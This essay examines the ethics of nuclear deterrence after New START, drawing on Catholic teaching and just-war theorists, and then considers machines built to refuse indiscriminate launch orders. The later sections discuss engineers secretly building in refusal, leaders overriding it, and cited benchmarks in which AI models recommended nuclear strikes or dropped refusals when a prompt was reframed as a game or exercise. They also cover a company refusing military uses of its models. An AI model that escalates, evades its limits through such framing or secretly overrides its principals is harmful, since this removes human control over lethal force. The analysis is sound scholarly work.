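The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me", but he apparently did not respond before the deadline. He later called for a new and "modernized" treaty.

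In the week New START expired, American and Russian negotiators meeting in the United Arab Emirates agreed that they needed to begin new talks quickly, according to Africanews' *US, Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (2026). But the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported no active negotiations that month and, for the first time in decades, no binding limits on the two arsenals. The United States wanted China to take part, but a Chinese spokesman said that China's forces were "not at all on the same scale" and that it would not join at this stage, according to PBS News' *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. SIPRI's survey, published in June, still recorded no replacement for the treaty.

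The declared policies of Russia and the United States both fail the condition that a deterrent exist **only to prevent nuclear use**. Russia's doctrine of November 2024 allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty. The United States declined in its 2022 review to make deterring nuclear attack the sole purpose of its nuclear weapons. The bishops also objected in 1983 to anything that blurs the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Russia has since fired a conventional version of its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. The same missile can carry nuclear warheads, so an enemy who sees one coming cannot be sure whether it is nuclear.

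**Sufficiency** is harder to judge, because what is enough depends on the adversary. Russia and the United States together hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, and it is hard to believe that either needs so many just to deter a nuclear attack. China has the best claim to be seeking sufficiency. It had about 620 warheads in January, roughly a seventh of SIPRI's figure for Russia, and Kristensen and Korda think its recent deployments are probably meant to strengthen its ability to retaliate. But it added about 20 warheads in a year, and it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States.

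The end of New START also makes it harder for a government to know when it has enough weapons. The treaty required both sides to declare their deployed forces, and those declarations have stopped. Planners who have to guess at an adversary's forces will probably guess high, which is how the small margin that worried Paul VI turns into an arms race. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* judged that both countries seemed poised to deploy more weapons even if they reached a new agreement.

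**Progress towards disarmament.** All nine nuclear-armed states strengthened their arsenals in 2025. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Because the new land-based missile is years late, the present one will stay in service until at least 2050. Britain announced in 2021 that it was raising its stockpile limit from 225 warheads to 260, and it no longer publishes how many it has. In 2025 it decided to buy 12 aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, which will give its air force a nuclear role for the first time since 1998.

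Russia's offer to keep the old limits was the most concrete gesture made by any of the nine nuclear-armed states. It would have given diplomats another year, but it would only have slowed the growth of arsenals. None of the nine can now plausibly claim to be using deterrence as a step towards disarmament.

### Whether the judgment of 1982 still stands

Francis and Leo may have reversed John Paul II. At Hiroshima, Francis called possession immoral without adding a condition, which supports this reading, because if possession is wrong in itself, it was also wrong in 1982.

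The Holy See Mission at the United Nations presents the record as continuous, stressing that the Church called for abolition from early on and never regarded deterrence as a permanent basis for peace. That is true, but it leaves out the Church's temporary acceptance of deterrence, which needs explaining. The Vatican official's 2014 account explains it better. Because John Paul II's acceptance was conditional, a later pope can withdraw it without contradicting him if he finds that governments are not moving towards disarmament, much as Cardinal Krol had predicted.

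This reading fits the facts of 2026, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Francis drew. If a permission depended on a condition that no longer holds, the permission ends, but the thing permitted is not necessarily wrong, because something else might justify it. Condemning the deterrent still requires the argument from intention or an argument about the risk of catastrophe. If the acceptance lapsed because of what governments did, a government that did better could presumably regain it, though neither Francis nor Leo has suggested this.

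The judgment might also still hold for some states. The bishops' criteria concern the conduct of each government, so a country with a small arsenal, a promise never to strike first and a serious offer to negotiate might pass where its rivals fail. This is a fair way to apply the criteria, and it avoids punishing a country for its enemy's refusals. No state clearly passes at present. China has a comparatively small arsenal but refuses to negotiate, and Britain has a smaller one but is raising the limit on its size.

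Those who defend conditional acceptance can still make a serious case based on the authority of the papal documents. Francis condemned possession in addresses, the same kind of document in which John Paul II had accepted deterrence. Leo's encyclical carries more weight, but there he denied that deterrence is indispensable, which is not the same as calling it wrong. A weaker argument relies on a description of the 1982 sentence, carried in Commonweal, as a "definitive conditioned moral acceptance", which suggests that later speeches cannot cancel it. Only the conditions could be definitive, however, since a judgment about "current conditions" has to change when they do.

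Krol's toleration of deterrence and Walzer's appeal to supreme emergency both depended on deterrence being indispensable, at least for the time being. A Catholic who accepts Leo's correction can no longer excuse deterrence on that ground and would have to find a form of it that is permissible in itself, as Ramsey tried to do.

Defenders can also argue that new weapons sometimes lead to disarmament, and that modernisation in 2026 might be the beginning of a bargain. In their 1988 report, the bishops quoted a study in which the Aspen Strategy Group held that Reagan's missile defence programme had prompted the Soviet Union to offer much larger cuts than American negotiators had obtained before. The 1987 agreement on missiles in Europe is another example, but NATO had offered from the outset to trade those missiles away. A government that wants the same excuse for its new submarines and missiles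 would have to make a similar offer, and in early 2026 there were no negotiations in which to make it.

Their strongest point is that even if the acceptance has lapsed, the Vatican's rule of 1976 still forbids leaving deterrence in a way that makes the world more dangerous. A government that disarmed alone and at once might do that. But it could safely take several steps without waiting for anyone else, such as promising not to use nuclear weapons first, refusing to raise its stockpile and removing cities from its war plans. A government that does none of these cannot blame its adversaries for the failure of the conditions.

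## Deciding what the people who carry out the order must do

A government that targets cities in its war plans relies on other people to destroy them. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) explains that an American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone's permission. But he cannot launch the missiles himself. Officers have to turn the keys, and others have to design, build and maintain the weapons years beforehand. Each of them might refuse, so the moral debate has to cover them as well as the leader.

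### Why obedience is no defence

Soldiers have often argued that a private person cannot judge a war and must obey his government. Anscombe thought this was sometimes true, especially about the causes of a war. A conscript may have no way of knowing whether his government negotiated honestly before it sent him to fight. But she denied that this argument could excuse anyone who joins in destroying a city. In her view such a person, like a Nazi massacring the inhabitants of a village, is "too obviously marked out as ..." to use it.

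The word "obviously" matters here, because nobody needs secret intelligence to know that children live in cities. Her account of authority supports the same conclusion, because soldiers get their right to kill from their rulers, who have no right to murder and so cannot pass one on.

### What the bishops told the armed forces

The National Conference of Catholic Bishops wrote in paragraph 148 of *The Challenge of Peace* that no Christian can rightfully carry out orders "deliberately aimed at killing non-combatants", even in retaliation.

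The bishops had said much the same in 1976, in a passage quoted in Davidson's *Religious Strategists* (1983). The earlier passage was broader, since it applied to all members of the armed forces and also covered orders that violated "some other moral norm". The difference matters for an officer ordered to fire at the sixty military targets in Moscow. The planners of that attack could deny aiming at civilians, so paragraph 148 does not clearly cover it. The officer would have to work out his duty from what the bishops wrote elsewhere about proportionality.

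In *Excerpts from The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops explains why it relies on individuals (paragraphs 231 to 233). The bishops wrote that moral principles restrain power only when policies reflect them and "individuals practice them". A government may require military service if it shows that it is necessary, but "no state may demand blind obedience". The bishops also wanted the law to protect selective conscientious objectors, who refuse to fight in a particular war because of its aims or methods, though they approved of requiring these objectors to do some other service.

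In paragraph 311 of *The Challenge of Peace*, the US bishops reminded everyone in the chain of command that military manuals already prohibited certain actions, especially those that harm innocent civilians. They called refusing such actions "not an act of cowardice or treason but one of courage and patriotism". They appealed to the soldier's own professional standards, so that he need not feel he was choosing his Church over his country.

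They also asked commanders to design battle plans that minimize death and suffering, and warned against training that dulls people's sensibilities or teaches them to hate the enemy. In paragraph 314 they asked whether military personnel were being treated as mere instruments, "insensitive as the weapons they use". They worried about what war does to soldiers, but the warning is also relevant to paragraph 148, since a person trained to feel nothing about killing is less likely to refuse an order to massacre.

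### Crews who rehearse what they must refuse

The bishops therefore accepted the deterrent for a time but told its crews to refuse to carry out indiscriminate attacks, even though many people thought the deterrent depended on the threat of such attacks. They did not explain how the two positions could work together. They wrote that they had no wish "to create problems for Catholics in the armed forces", and that their teaching posed "a special challenge" to the military profession. They almost certainly gave the crews some thought, because one of the five bishops on the drafting committee, John O'Connor, ran the Church's military ministry, according to Time.

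Quinlan noted that a deterrent needs thousands of people who constantly train, plan and maintain equipment. On his reading of the letter, they would have to choose targets and rehearse launches while resolving never to fire in any circumstances. He thought this very different from the existing situation, in which crews merely hoped and expected never to fire. He complained that the bishops had nowhere recognised how extraordinary this demand was. If many of these people came to feel that they were "living a lie", they might leave, and the deterrent would decay.

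Quinlan's criticism depends on his view that the bishops had forbidden almost every use. If they left room for a small strike on an isolated base, a crew could rehearse that strike sincerely and still refuse to attack a city. The White House's assurance about Soviet civilians also implied that crews would never receive the order they had to refuse. But the same crews would have to carry out any massive retaliation.

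The armed forces noticed the problem too. Before the bishops issued the letter, Air & Space Forces Magazine urged them to think hard about the damage it might do. After it came out, Davidson, an army chaplain who taught ethics at the Army War College, briefed the Army's senior staff. They worried most about whether Catholic soldiers would still follow orders about nuclear weapons. Davidson also reports that Kermit Johnson, a former chief of chaplains, had retired a year early rather than cooperate with President Reagan's nuclear policies.

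Francis Winters had gone further in 1981. Davidson quotes his conclusion that, if the bishops were right about the damage a nuclear exchange would do, Catholics in the line of command could not in conscience use or threaten to use these weapons, and had to resign. Davidson thought the government should keep the threat, even as a lesser evil, and should not announce that it would never use the weapons. This may be good advice for a president deciding what to say in public, but it leaves open what an officer should do when the order arrives.

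### Formal and material cooperation

Winters recommended resignation, whereas the bishops told crews to refuse certain orders and did not tell them to leave. Which advice is right depends on whether merely serving is wrong.

Catholic moralists distinguish two ways of helping a wrongdoer. In formal cooperation, the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, and this is always wrong. In material cooperation, he contributes to the wrong without intending it, as when a shopkeeper sells a crowbar to a man who might be a burglar. Material cooperation may be permissible if what the helper does is not wrong in itself and he has a good enough reason. He needs a stronger reason when the wrong is graver, when his help is closer to it, and when the wrong could not happen without him.

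A helper cannot make his cooperation material just by disliking the result. The servant in Anscombe's example may care only about keeping his job, but if he holds the ladder so that his criminal master can climb in, he has chosen to help with the crime as a means of keeping the job.

An officer who knowingly launches a missile at a city does more than cooperate, because he kills people himself. The distinction is more useful for judging his years on duty before any order comes.

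An officer who knows that his orders may include destroying a city, and is willing to carry them out, conditionally intends to kill the innocent. His cooperation is therefore formal, even if he sincerely hopes the order will never come. Kavka might still defend forming the intention, but the bishops' rule in paragraph 178 excludes that defence.

An officer who privately means to refuse an order to destroy a city does not share the intention to destroy it, so his cooperation is material. He may have good reasons for staying. He is helping to prevent a nuclear war, he could carry out a permissible strike, and if he left, his replacement might be willing to destroy a city. But he is also helping to maintain a force in which others will obey, and he is deceiving commanders who rely on him. His reasons for staying are weaker if the government is no longer using deterrence as a step towards disarmament.

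An officer who resolves to refuse an indiscriminate order also faces Anscombe's objection to intentions that amount to a little speech to oneself. His resolve may be no more than that if he has practised launching hundreds of times and it has never affected anything he does. He could show that he means it by asking what his missiles would hit, or by telling his superiors which orders he would not follow. But he would then probably lose his post, and with it the chance to refuse.

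**The designer.** Most designers are further from the attack than the officer is, and their work may serve several purposes. Someone who improves a missile's guidance may make it possible to use a smaller warhead and kill fewer civilians, but someone who makes a warhead larger to destroy more of a city shares the intention to kill the people there. The officer can still refuse when the order comes. The designer has to decide whether to refuse before he hands the weapon over, because it will work whatever he thinks by then. This is especially important if he is designing a machine to replace the officer.

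The bishops seem to have softened their advice to people in this position. Time's *America's Roman Catholic leadership denounces nuclear weapons* quotes a version in which they told workers in nuclear arms factories that they had judged "even the threat to use such weapons" immoral. In paragraph 318 of the final letter, they told workers only that they had ruled out "certain uses", and that they did not presume to have clear answers. They promised support both to those who left the industry and to those who stayed. Quinlan noticed that the bishops never explained "certain". The change makes sense, because they could hardly call the threat immoral while conditionally accepting deterrence, but it left the designer with very little guidance.

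### Whose intention makes the threat

The bishops never directly answered their own question, in paragraph 137, about whether officials, military personnel or citizens make the threat.

The leader speaks for the state and would give the order, so it is natural to look first at what he intends. But an enemy has nothing to fear from a leader whom nobody will obey. The leader and the crew may also intend different things:

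| | The crew would obey | The crew would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader means the threat** | Both intend the massacre | Only the leader intends it, and this crew will not carry it out |
| **The leader is bluffing** | The crew are willing to commit a massacre that the leader will not order | Nobody intends it, though the enemy may believe that they do |

A leader who means the threat is not excused because his crew would refuse, just as a man who hires a killer is not excused because the killer turns out to be a policeman. A leader's private decision to bluff also does not excuse a crew who would obey him, which is why Ramsey gave up his defence of the bluff. Each person has to answer for his own intention, so no one person's intention seems to settle whether the deterrent is murderous. A deterrent can involve a murderous intention at one level of command and not at another.

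Grisez held that anyone, at any level, who shares the deterrent's intent to kill must repent and immediately help to dismantle it. This would include a voter who supports a candidate for his willingness to destroy Russian cities. A voter who opposes attacks on cities does not share that intent, even though her taxes help to pay for the weapons.

The bishops wrote in paragraph 326 that Americans share responsibility for the situation and cannot evade responsibility for trying to resolve it. Citizens do bear this responsibility, because a democracy cannot keep a deterrent for long without public support, as Quinlan pointed out. But it does not make them legitimate targets, since voting is neither fighting nor supplying those who fight.

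### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering was an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam. In 1973, while training to launch nuclear missiles, he asked his instructor how he could know that an order to fire had come from a sane president. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he had assumed that some system of checks must prevent one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

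The question was realistic. Richard Nixon was drinking heavily as the Watergate scandal worsened, and had told dinner guests that he could leave the room and 70 million people would be dead within 25 minutes. Slate reports that his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was said to have asked commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the president.

The Air Force removed Hering from the course. He told a board of inquiry that his oath as an officer required him to carry out only lawful orders, so he had to know whether a launch order was lawful. The Air Force replied that this went beyond his "need to know". Hering said that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". After two years of appeals he had to leave the service and became a long-distance lorry driver.

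Hering had not refused to launch, and he was apparently willing to fire on a lawful order. He questioned who was giving the order, not whom it would kill. That was less than the bishops asked of Catholic officers ten years later, but his question still ended his career.

His case also reveals a practical problem with paragraph 148. An officer can refuse to destroy a city only if he knows that he is being ordered to destroy one. The launch procedure lets him check that the order is authentic, but not that it is lawful. Unlike Quinlan's crews, who knew what they were rehearsing, an officer who does not know his target cannot tell whether he would be committing murder. If his superiors will not tell him, he has to decide before he accepts the post whether he can trust them never to order murder.

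Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who later studied nuclear command for Congress, told Slate that nobody had yet found an answer to Hering's question. Decades later, Hering said that he had thought his actions proper "but felt shame", and that he would ask the question again.

### Refusing orders in 2026

Timothy Broglio, the Catholic archbishop for the US military, returned to the subject on BBC radio on 18 January 2026, when he discussed troops who might be ordered to attack Greenland (DeCosse, *Archbishop Broglio's Comments on Conscience Exemplify Catholic Morality*). He said it would be "morally acceptable" for them to disobey, within the realm of their own conscience. But he added that it would be very difficult for a soldier to disobey alone, and that doing so might put the soldier in "an untenable situation", according to Military Times' *Archbishop says it's morally acceptable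 for troops to defy orders* (2026).

Broglio's statement that troops may disobey sounds weaker than the bishops' statement in paragraph 148 that Christians must not carry out the order, but the two concern different kinds of orders. An attack on Greenland would be wrong because the United States had no just cause, and Anscombe allowed that a soldier may sometimes leave that judgment to his government. Broglio left more to the individual conscience than she did in judging whether a war has a just cause. He was not discussing an order to massacre civilians, and nothing he said suggests that a soldier would be free to obey one.

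Marine Corps Times reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Navy veteran, and several other members of Congress made a video calling on troops to refuse unlawful orders. American military law already requires troops to refuse orders that are "manifestly" unlawful, but the newsletter Window Light points out that the law presumes an order to be lawful until someone proves otherwise.

Brenner Fissell, a law professor at Villanova University, told Military Times that American law "does not track Catholic ethics". It recognises people who object to all war, but not the selective objectors whom the bishops wanted it to protect in 1983. A service member who disobeys an order he thinks is unlawful takes a risk, because he cannot know in advance whether a court will agree. A missile officer would have to take that risk within minutes, perhaps without knowing where his missiles would land.

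## Judging a force whose executors are built to refuse indiscriminate attacks

A missile officer may not know what his missiles would hit, and his commanders do not know whether he would refuse to fire them. Engineers could reduce both uncertainties by adding to the chain of command a refusing executor, a machine that receives the target along with the order and will not carry out an indiscriminate attack, no matter who orders it.

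Anscombe, Ramsey and the American bishops judged forces run by people. Walzer and Lackey imagined machines that retaliate automatically, but not machines that refuse indiscriminate attacks. Anyone who applies their tests to an executor built to refuse is therefore extending them, and sometimes has to guess how these writers would have answered.

Lawyers have done the most closely related work. In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI". According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), they propose that designers make AI agents refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The proposal relies on the law of agency, which assumes that a human agent must still obey the law while serving an employer. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says that the threat of sanctions may not deter an AI agent whose motives differ from a person's,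 which is a reason to build in obedience to the law instead of relying on punishment.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) calls for a binding ban on AI systems making launch decisions, even under human oversight. The just-war tests apply to what leaders intend as well as to what a machine does.

### Three orders

Suppose that a country has suffered a nuclear attack and its leaders are considering three possible replies. The casualty figures are invented.

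| | Order A | Order B | Order C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A remote missile field | A command bunker in the capital | The capital's people |
| Civilians killed | 2,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Machine that checks only the target | Carries it out | Carries it out | Refuses |
| Anscombe | Probably not murder | Possibly murder | Murder |
| Ramsey | Permissible if proportionate | Discriminate, but almost certainly disproportionate | Forbidden |
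| The 1983 letter | Not clearly forbidden | Condemned | Condemned |

Order C is a countervalue attack. Its planners want to hurt the enemy government by killing the people of its capital, so Anscombe would call it murder. Ramsey's rule of discrimination forbids it whatever the stakes, and the bishops told Christians to refuse such an order even in retaliation.

Order A resembles the careful bombing of a dockyard, which Anscombe did not call murder. She might still have asked how close the 2,000 people live, since she later suspected that causing some deaths as certain side effects could be murder. Ramsey would ask what the strike achieves. The 2,000 deaths may be proportionate if the field still holds missiles that could destroy more cities, but the strike protects nobody if the silos are empty. The bishops left room for such an attack only in retaliation, and would also have asked how the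 enemy was likely to respond.

Order B is harder because the leaders can truthfully say that they want to destroy the bunker and would be glad to find the city empty. Ramsey would accept that the attack is discriminate, then ask whether any bunker is worth half a million lives. The bishops refused to excuse a million "unintentional" deaths near a military target, and nothing in their reasoning suggests they would excuse half as many. It is less clear how Anscombe would judge the order. Someone who destroys most of a city to reach one building has arguably made the city his target, but he can still name a purely military objective.

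A machine that checks only the target would therefore refuse Order C and carry out Order B, even though both would kill the same number of people. Its designers might choose this rule in good faith, since it matches the wording of paragraph 148 of the bishops' letter. A soldier can also consult what the bishops wrote about proportionality, but a machine with only that rule cannot. The rule is easy to evade, because leaders who want to kill the people of a capital can usually find a bunker there and order an attack on it.

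One remedy is a machine that could refuse any attack for which a less destructive weapon would do. This is close to the rule that Sagan and Lewis proposed for American planners. If a smaller warhead would destroy the bunker and kill 20,000 people instead of 500,000, leaders who insist on the larger one must want something besides the bunker's destruction. The rule therefore tests the leaders' purpose without requiring the machine to know what they are thinking. But it doesn't help if the bunker is so deep that only the largest warhead will reach it.

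The designers could also limit civilian deaths. A limit of 10,000 per attack would allow Order A and block Order B. Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, since Quinlan was right that the acceptable harm varies with what the attack would prevent. A per-attack limit would also fail to stop a large war made up of small attacks. Three hundred attacks like Order A would each be within the limit but would together kill 600,000 people, more than Order B. To prevent this, the machine would have to keep a running total for the whole war. With a total limit of 10,000, it would refuse further attacks after five like Order A.

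Under any of these rules, a refusing executor needs accurate information about where the missile is going, who lives there and whether the enemy has already used nuclear weapons. If it doesn't know whether the enemy has used them, it might carry out Order A as a first strike, which the bishops condemned on any scale. Leaders who control its information could also tell it that the capital is a missile field.

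### What leaders can intend when the machine will refuse

The argument from intention applies before anyone gives an order. Whether an executor built to refuse affects that argument depends mainly on what the leaders know.

If the leaders know that the machine will refuse Order C and that nobody can make it obey, it seems that they cannot intend to carry out a massacre with it. A man who knows that his pistol is empty can threaten someone with it, but he cannot intend to shoot anyone with it. The leaders may wish the enemy's people dead, which is a moral fault, but wishing for their deaths is different from intending to kill them.

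Lackey's reply to Bishop Butler, that people can form intentions for contingencies they never expect, does not apply here. A householder who never expects a fire can intend to use her extinguisher if one breaks out, because she believes it would work. The leaders cannot intend the massacre, even if they fully expect a war, because they know the executors would refuse the order.

This argument requires leaders to be practically certain that the machine will refuse. People often intend things they will probably fail to do, as an archer intends to hit a distant target. If the machine refuses 99 times out of 100, a leader could give Order C in the hope that this will be the exception, and would then intend the massacre. The machine's reliability therefore affects what leaders can intend as well as what would happen in a war.

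The leaders might also intend to destroy the city in another way, perhaps with crewed bombers. Anscombe would have looked at what they were doing, whatever they told themselves. If they say they have given up massacre but keep cities on their target lists and buy warheads useful only against cities, they need some other explanation for doing so.

One explanation is that the leaders are bluffing. A refusing executor partly answers the objection that led Ramsey to give up the bluff, since the machine at the end of the chain would not obey. But the planners who prepared the attack and the officers who would pass on the order might still believe the machine would obey. The leaders could avoid this only by telling them all, and then the bluff would probably not stay secret for long.

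Now suppose that the engineers built in the refusal without telling the leaders. The leaders expect Order C to succeed, and they have approved the targets and paid for the weapons on that basis. Their conditional intention is the same as it would be if the machine were obedient. If they gave the order, they would be like a man who tries to poison someone with sugar that his chemist sold him as poison. He has attempted murder, although his victim is unharmed.

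Two principles that usually condemn the same deterrents lead to different judgments of this design. The secret refusal does nothing to excuse the leaders under the argument from intention. McMahan's principle is that it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, and by that standard the force is much better than an obedient one, because a massacre is much less likely. The engineers, like an officer who privately means to refuse, are deceiving the government that employs them. But they can test the refusal in advance, whereas the officer may not know whether he means it until the order comes.

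A third design lets the leaders override the refusal. If they plan to do so whenever they want to destroy a city, they intend the massacre despite the extra step. If they have not decided whether they would, Kenny would say that they are keeping murder as an option. An override that took a month's work in a factory would be of little use in a war lasting a few hours, and leaders who knew this would be in almost the same position as leaders with no override. A code carried by the president, however, could be used during such a war. If a second person has to enter the code, she is also an executor, and what the bishops told missile crews about refusing orders applies to her.

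The override could also work in only one direction, so that people could always stop an attack the machine would allow but could never force it to carry out one it refuses. This seems the best of these designs because it keeps people in control of killing without letting anyone order a massacre.

A machine that checks only the target would still let the leaders intend Order B. The bishops held that deterrence may not include an intention to violate proportionality, so a government that knows its machine will destroy the bunker and plans to use it that way does not meet their standard.

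### What Leo XIV wrote about machines and killing

Leo XIV discusses AI in war in paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. His main conclusion, in paragraph 198, is that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems", as quoted in the American bishops' conference briefing *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026). He reasons that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He also argues that people resort to violence more easily when technology lets them attack without seeing a human face.

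The bishops' conference finds three demands in paragraph 200: a clear chain of responsibility that leads to a human being, human control of lethal force, and rules agreed between nations that curb the arms race and protect civilians. According to Arms Control Today's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026), Leo said at the launch that AI "needs to be disarmed" and compared this to the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament.

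Leo bans entrusting the decision to kill to a machine. His ban may therefore allow a machine that can hold back an attack but cannot decide to make one.

If a machine can only withhold an attack, people still choose the target and give the order, and a human crew fires the missile, but the machine can block the launch. A machine that can also launch replaces the crew. Even the Soviet system known as Dead Hand left a person in control, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). If communications with the leadership failed, the system would pass the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker.

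The distinction largely answers Leo's objection. If the lock wrongly lets an attack through, the people who ordered it and fired the missile are still responsible for it. If it wrongly blocks an attack, the leaders can check their information and ask again, whereas nobody can call back a ballistic missile.

But holding back can also do irreversible harm. If a machine blocked an interceptor while an enemy missile was approaching, people who could have been saved might die. Even blocking Order A might lead to deaths if the field still held missiles ready to fire. The case for a lock is strongest for attacks like Order C, where killing is the purpose and people have the least reason to hurry.

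A lock might also encourage people to stop judging for themselves. To refuse Order B, the machine has to compare deaths with a limit, and Leo denies that moral judgment can be reduced to calculation. The designers could reply that they are only setting an outer limit, just as an engineer who fits a speed limiter to a lorry doesn't claim that every lower speed is safe. But an officer who trusts the lock may assume that any attack it allows is permissible. He would then be leaving a lethal decision to the machine, even though he fires the missile himself.

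*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a design that tries to avoid this. Its "legal interlock" blocks any engagement outside the mission plan, while the commander and a legal officer still judge discrimination and proportionality. This comes close to what Leo asks for. But because the interlock checks only against the plan, it would presumably allow Order C if the plan included it.

It also matters whether the machine joins the human crew or replaces it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a crew would refuse Order C half the time and a machine would refuse it nine times out of ten. If the machine joins the crew and their failures are independent, the chance that both would let the attack through is 5 per cent; if it replaces the crew, the chance is 10 per cent. A government that replaced its crew could rightly call the new force safer than the old one, which had a 50 per cent chance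 of letting the attack through. But it would also have removed the only people in the chain who could refuse for reasons of conscience, and a machine that can launch might do so by mistake.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* proposes a ban on any AI in the process of deploying nuclear weapons, which might exclude even a lock. The paper's reasons are that AI systems act fast and are unpredictable, opaque and liable to drift. These are strong reasons not to let a machine launch missiles, but weaker reasons to ban a lock that human crews could not use to start an attack. A lock can still drift, though, and nobody may notice that it has stopped refusing until someone orders an attack it should refuse.

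### How often AI models refuse

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are the closest existing thing to a machine that could understand an order and refuse it. Recent experiments give some idea of how they behave in nuclear crises, although the models played leaders or advisers rather than executors receiving orders.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise governments in 151 scenarios. About half the scenarios concerned a crisis or conflict, and in these the models chose among five options, ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times. Of the 380,560 answers, only six were refusals. At least one of these had nothing to do with protecting civilians. The model declined to say whether Russia should join a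 treaty banning nuclear tests, on the grounds that nuclear policy was too sensitive to discuss.

The low number does not show that the models would obey Order C. A model that objected to nuclear war could choose a peaceful option, and all eight models chose no escalation more often than any other single option. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

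*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) came closer to testing whether models would recommend a massacre. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state on whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the state was certain to win without the strike. Across 30 runs in English, four models recommended launching every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. But when the state was losing and only a launch could save it, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended launching in 90 per cent of runs.

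The models' responses depended heavily on the prompt's wording and language. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. In the version where the strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones.

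This is a problem for anyone who wants an executor that refuses. Real missile crews rehearse constantly, and a machine would have to rehearse with them. If it obeys Order C whenever it takes the order to be an exercise, leaders can get it to carry out a real attack by telling it that the attack is an exercise. To be reliable, the executor would have to refuse in rehearsals as well.

In Payne's simulation (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 tried to keep its strikes to military targets, and in one game it described a set of small strikes as "explicitly avoiding population centers". Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, threatened a full launch against the enemy's population centres and was the only model to deliberately choose all-out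 nuclear war, which it did once.

GPT-5.2's restraint resembles a rule that checks only the target. An executor following such a rule can still help to start a war that kills everyone it was trying to spare, and this danger of escalation was the one that worried the bishops most. It occurred in Payne's game, which included random accidents that sometimes made a move more extreme than the player intended. One of these accidents turned the limited strikes into all-out nuclear war.

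*WARBENCH* (2026) tested whether models complied with the laws of war in 136 military scenarios. It found more refusals than Jensen and colleagues did. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about 8 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 10 per cent. No model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although those scenarios were no less violent than the others.

Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations recorded in *WARBENCH*, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19 per cent. This suggests that the models were more likely to make the mistake in Order B than the one in Order C. The comparison is rough because another 27 per cent were attacks on protected sites, some of which may also have been indiscriminate.

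Even a 90 per cent refusal rate would be far too low for a nuclear force. If each answer were independent, a leader who gave Order C ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of being obeyed at least once. If a thousand missiles each had their own executor, and each executor refused 999 times out of 1,000, at least one missile would probably fly. Engineers could build something much more dependable than a chatbot, perhaps by combining a language model with a fixed list of forbidden targets. But at the refusal rates found so far, leaders could not be certain of refusal, so they could still intend the massacre.

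### The dispute between Anthropic and the US military

A government may object to machines that refuse orders. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, fell out with the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, over limits on military use of the models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company's terms ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The department demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February. Anthropic refused, and in March the department formally declared Claude a supply chain risk.

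These limits were terms in a contract, so the dispute does not show what Claude would do if someone gave it Order C. The department was also not asking for a machine that would massacre civilians. The laws of war forbid attacks aimed at civilians, and DW reported that the department's spokesman said it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, accused Anthropic of using the document that sets out Claude's values to "impose on Americans their corporate laws".

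Michael's concern was reasonable, because unelected private engineers who decide which orders a machine will refuse exercise power over a country's defence. But the concern applies much less to Order C. A government has no right to massacre civilians, so a company that refuses to help doesn't take away anything the government was entitled to.

The two sides had earlier argued about a different kind of refusal. In December 2025, according to Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help stop hypersonic missiles headed for the United States. People close to the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack, but people close to the company gave a different account. Shooting down a missile kills no civilians in the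 enemy's cities, and none of the just-war tests requires a machine to refuse to do it. A badly designed executor might refuse anyway, and fear of this may lead governments to reject all executors that can refuse orders.

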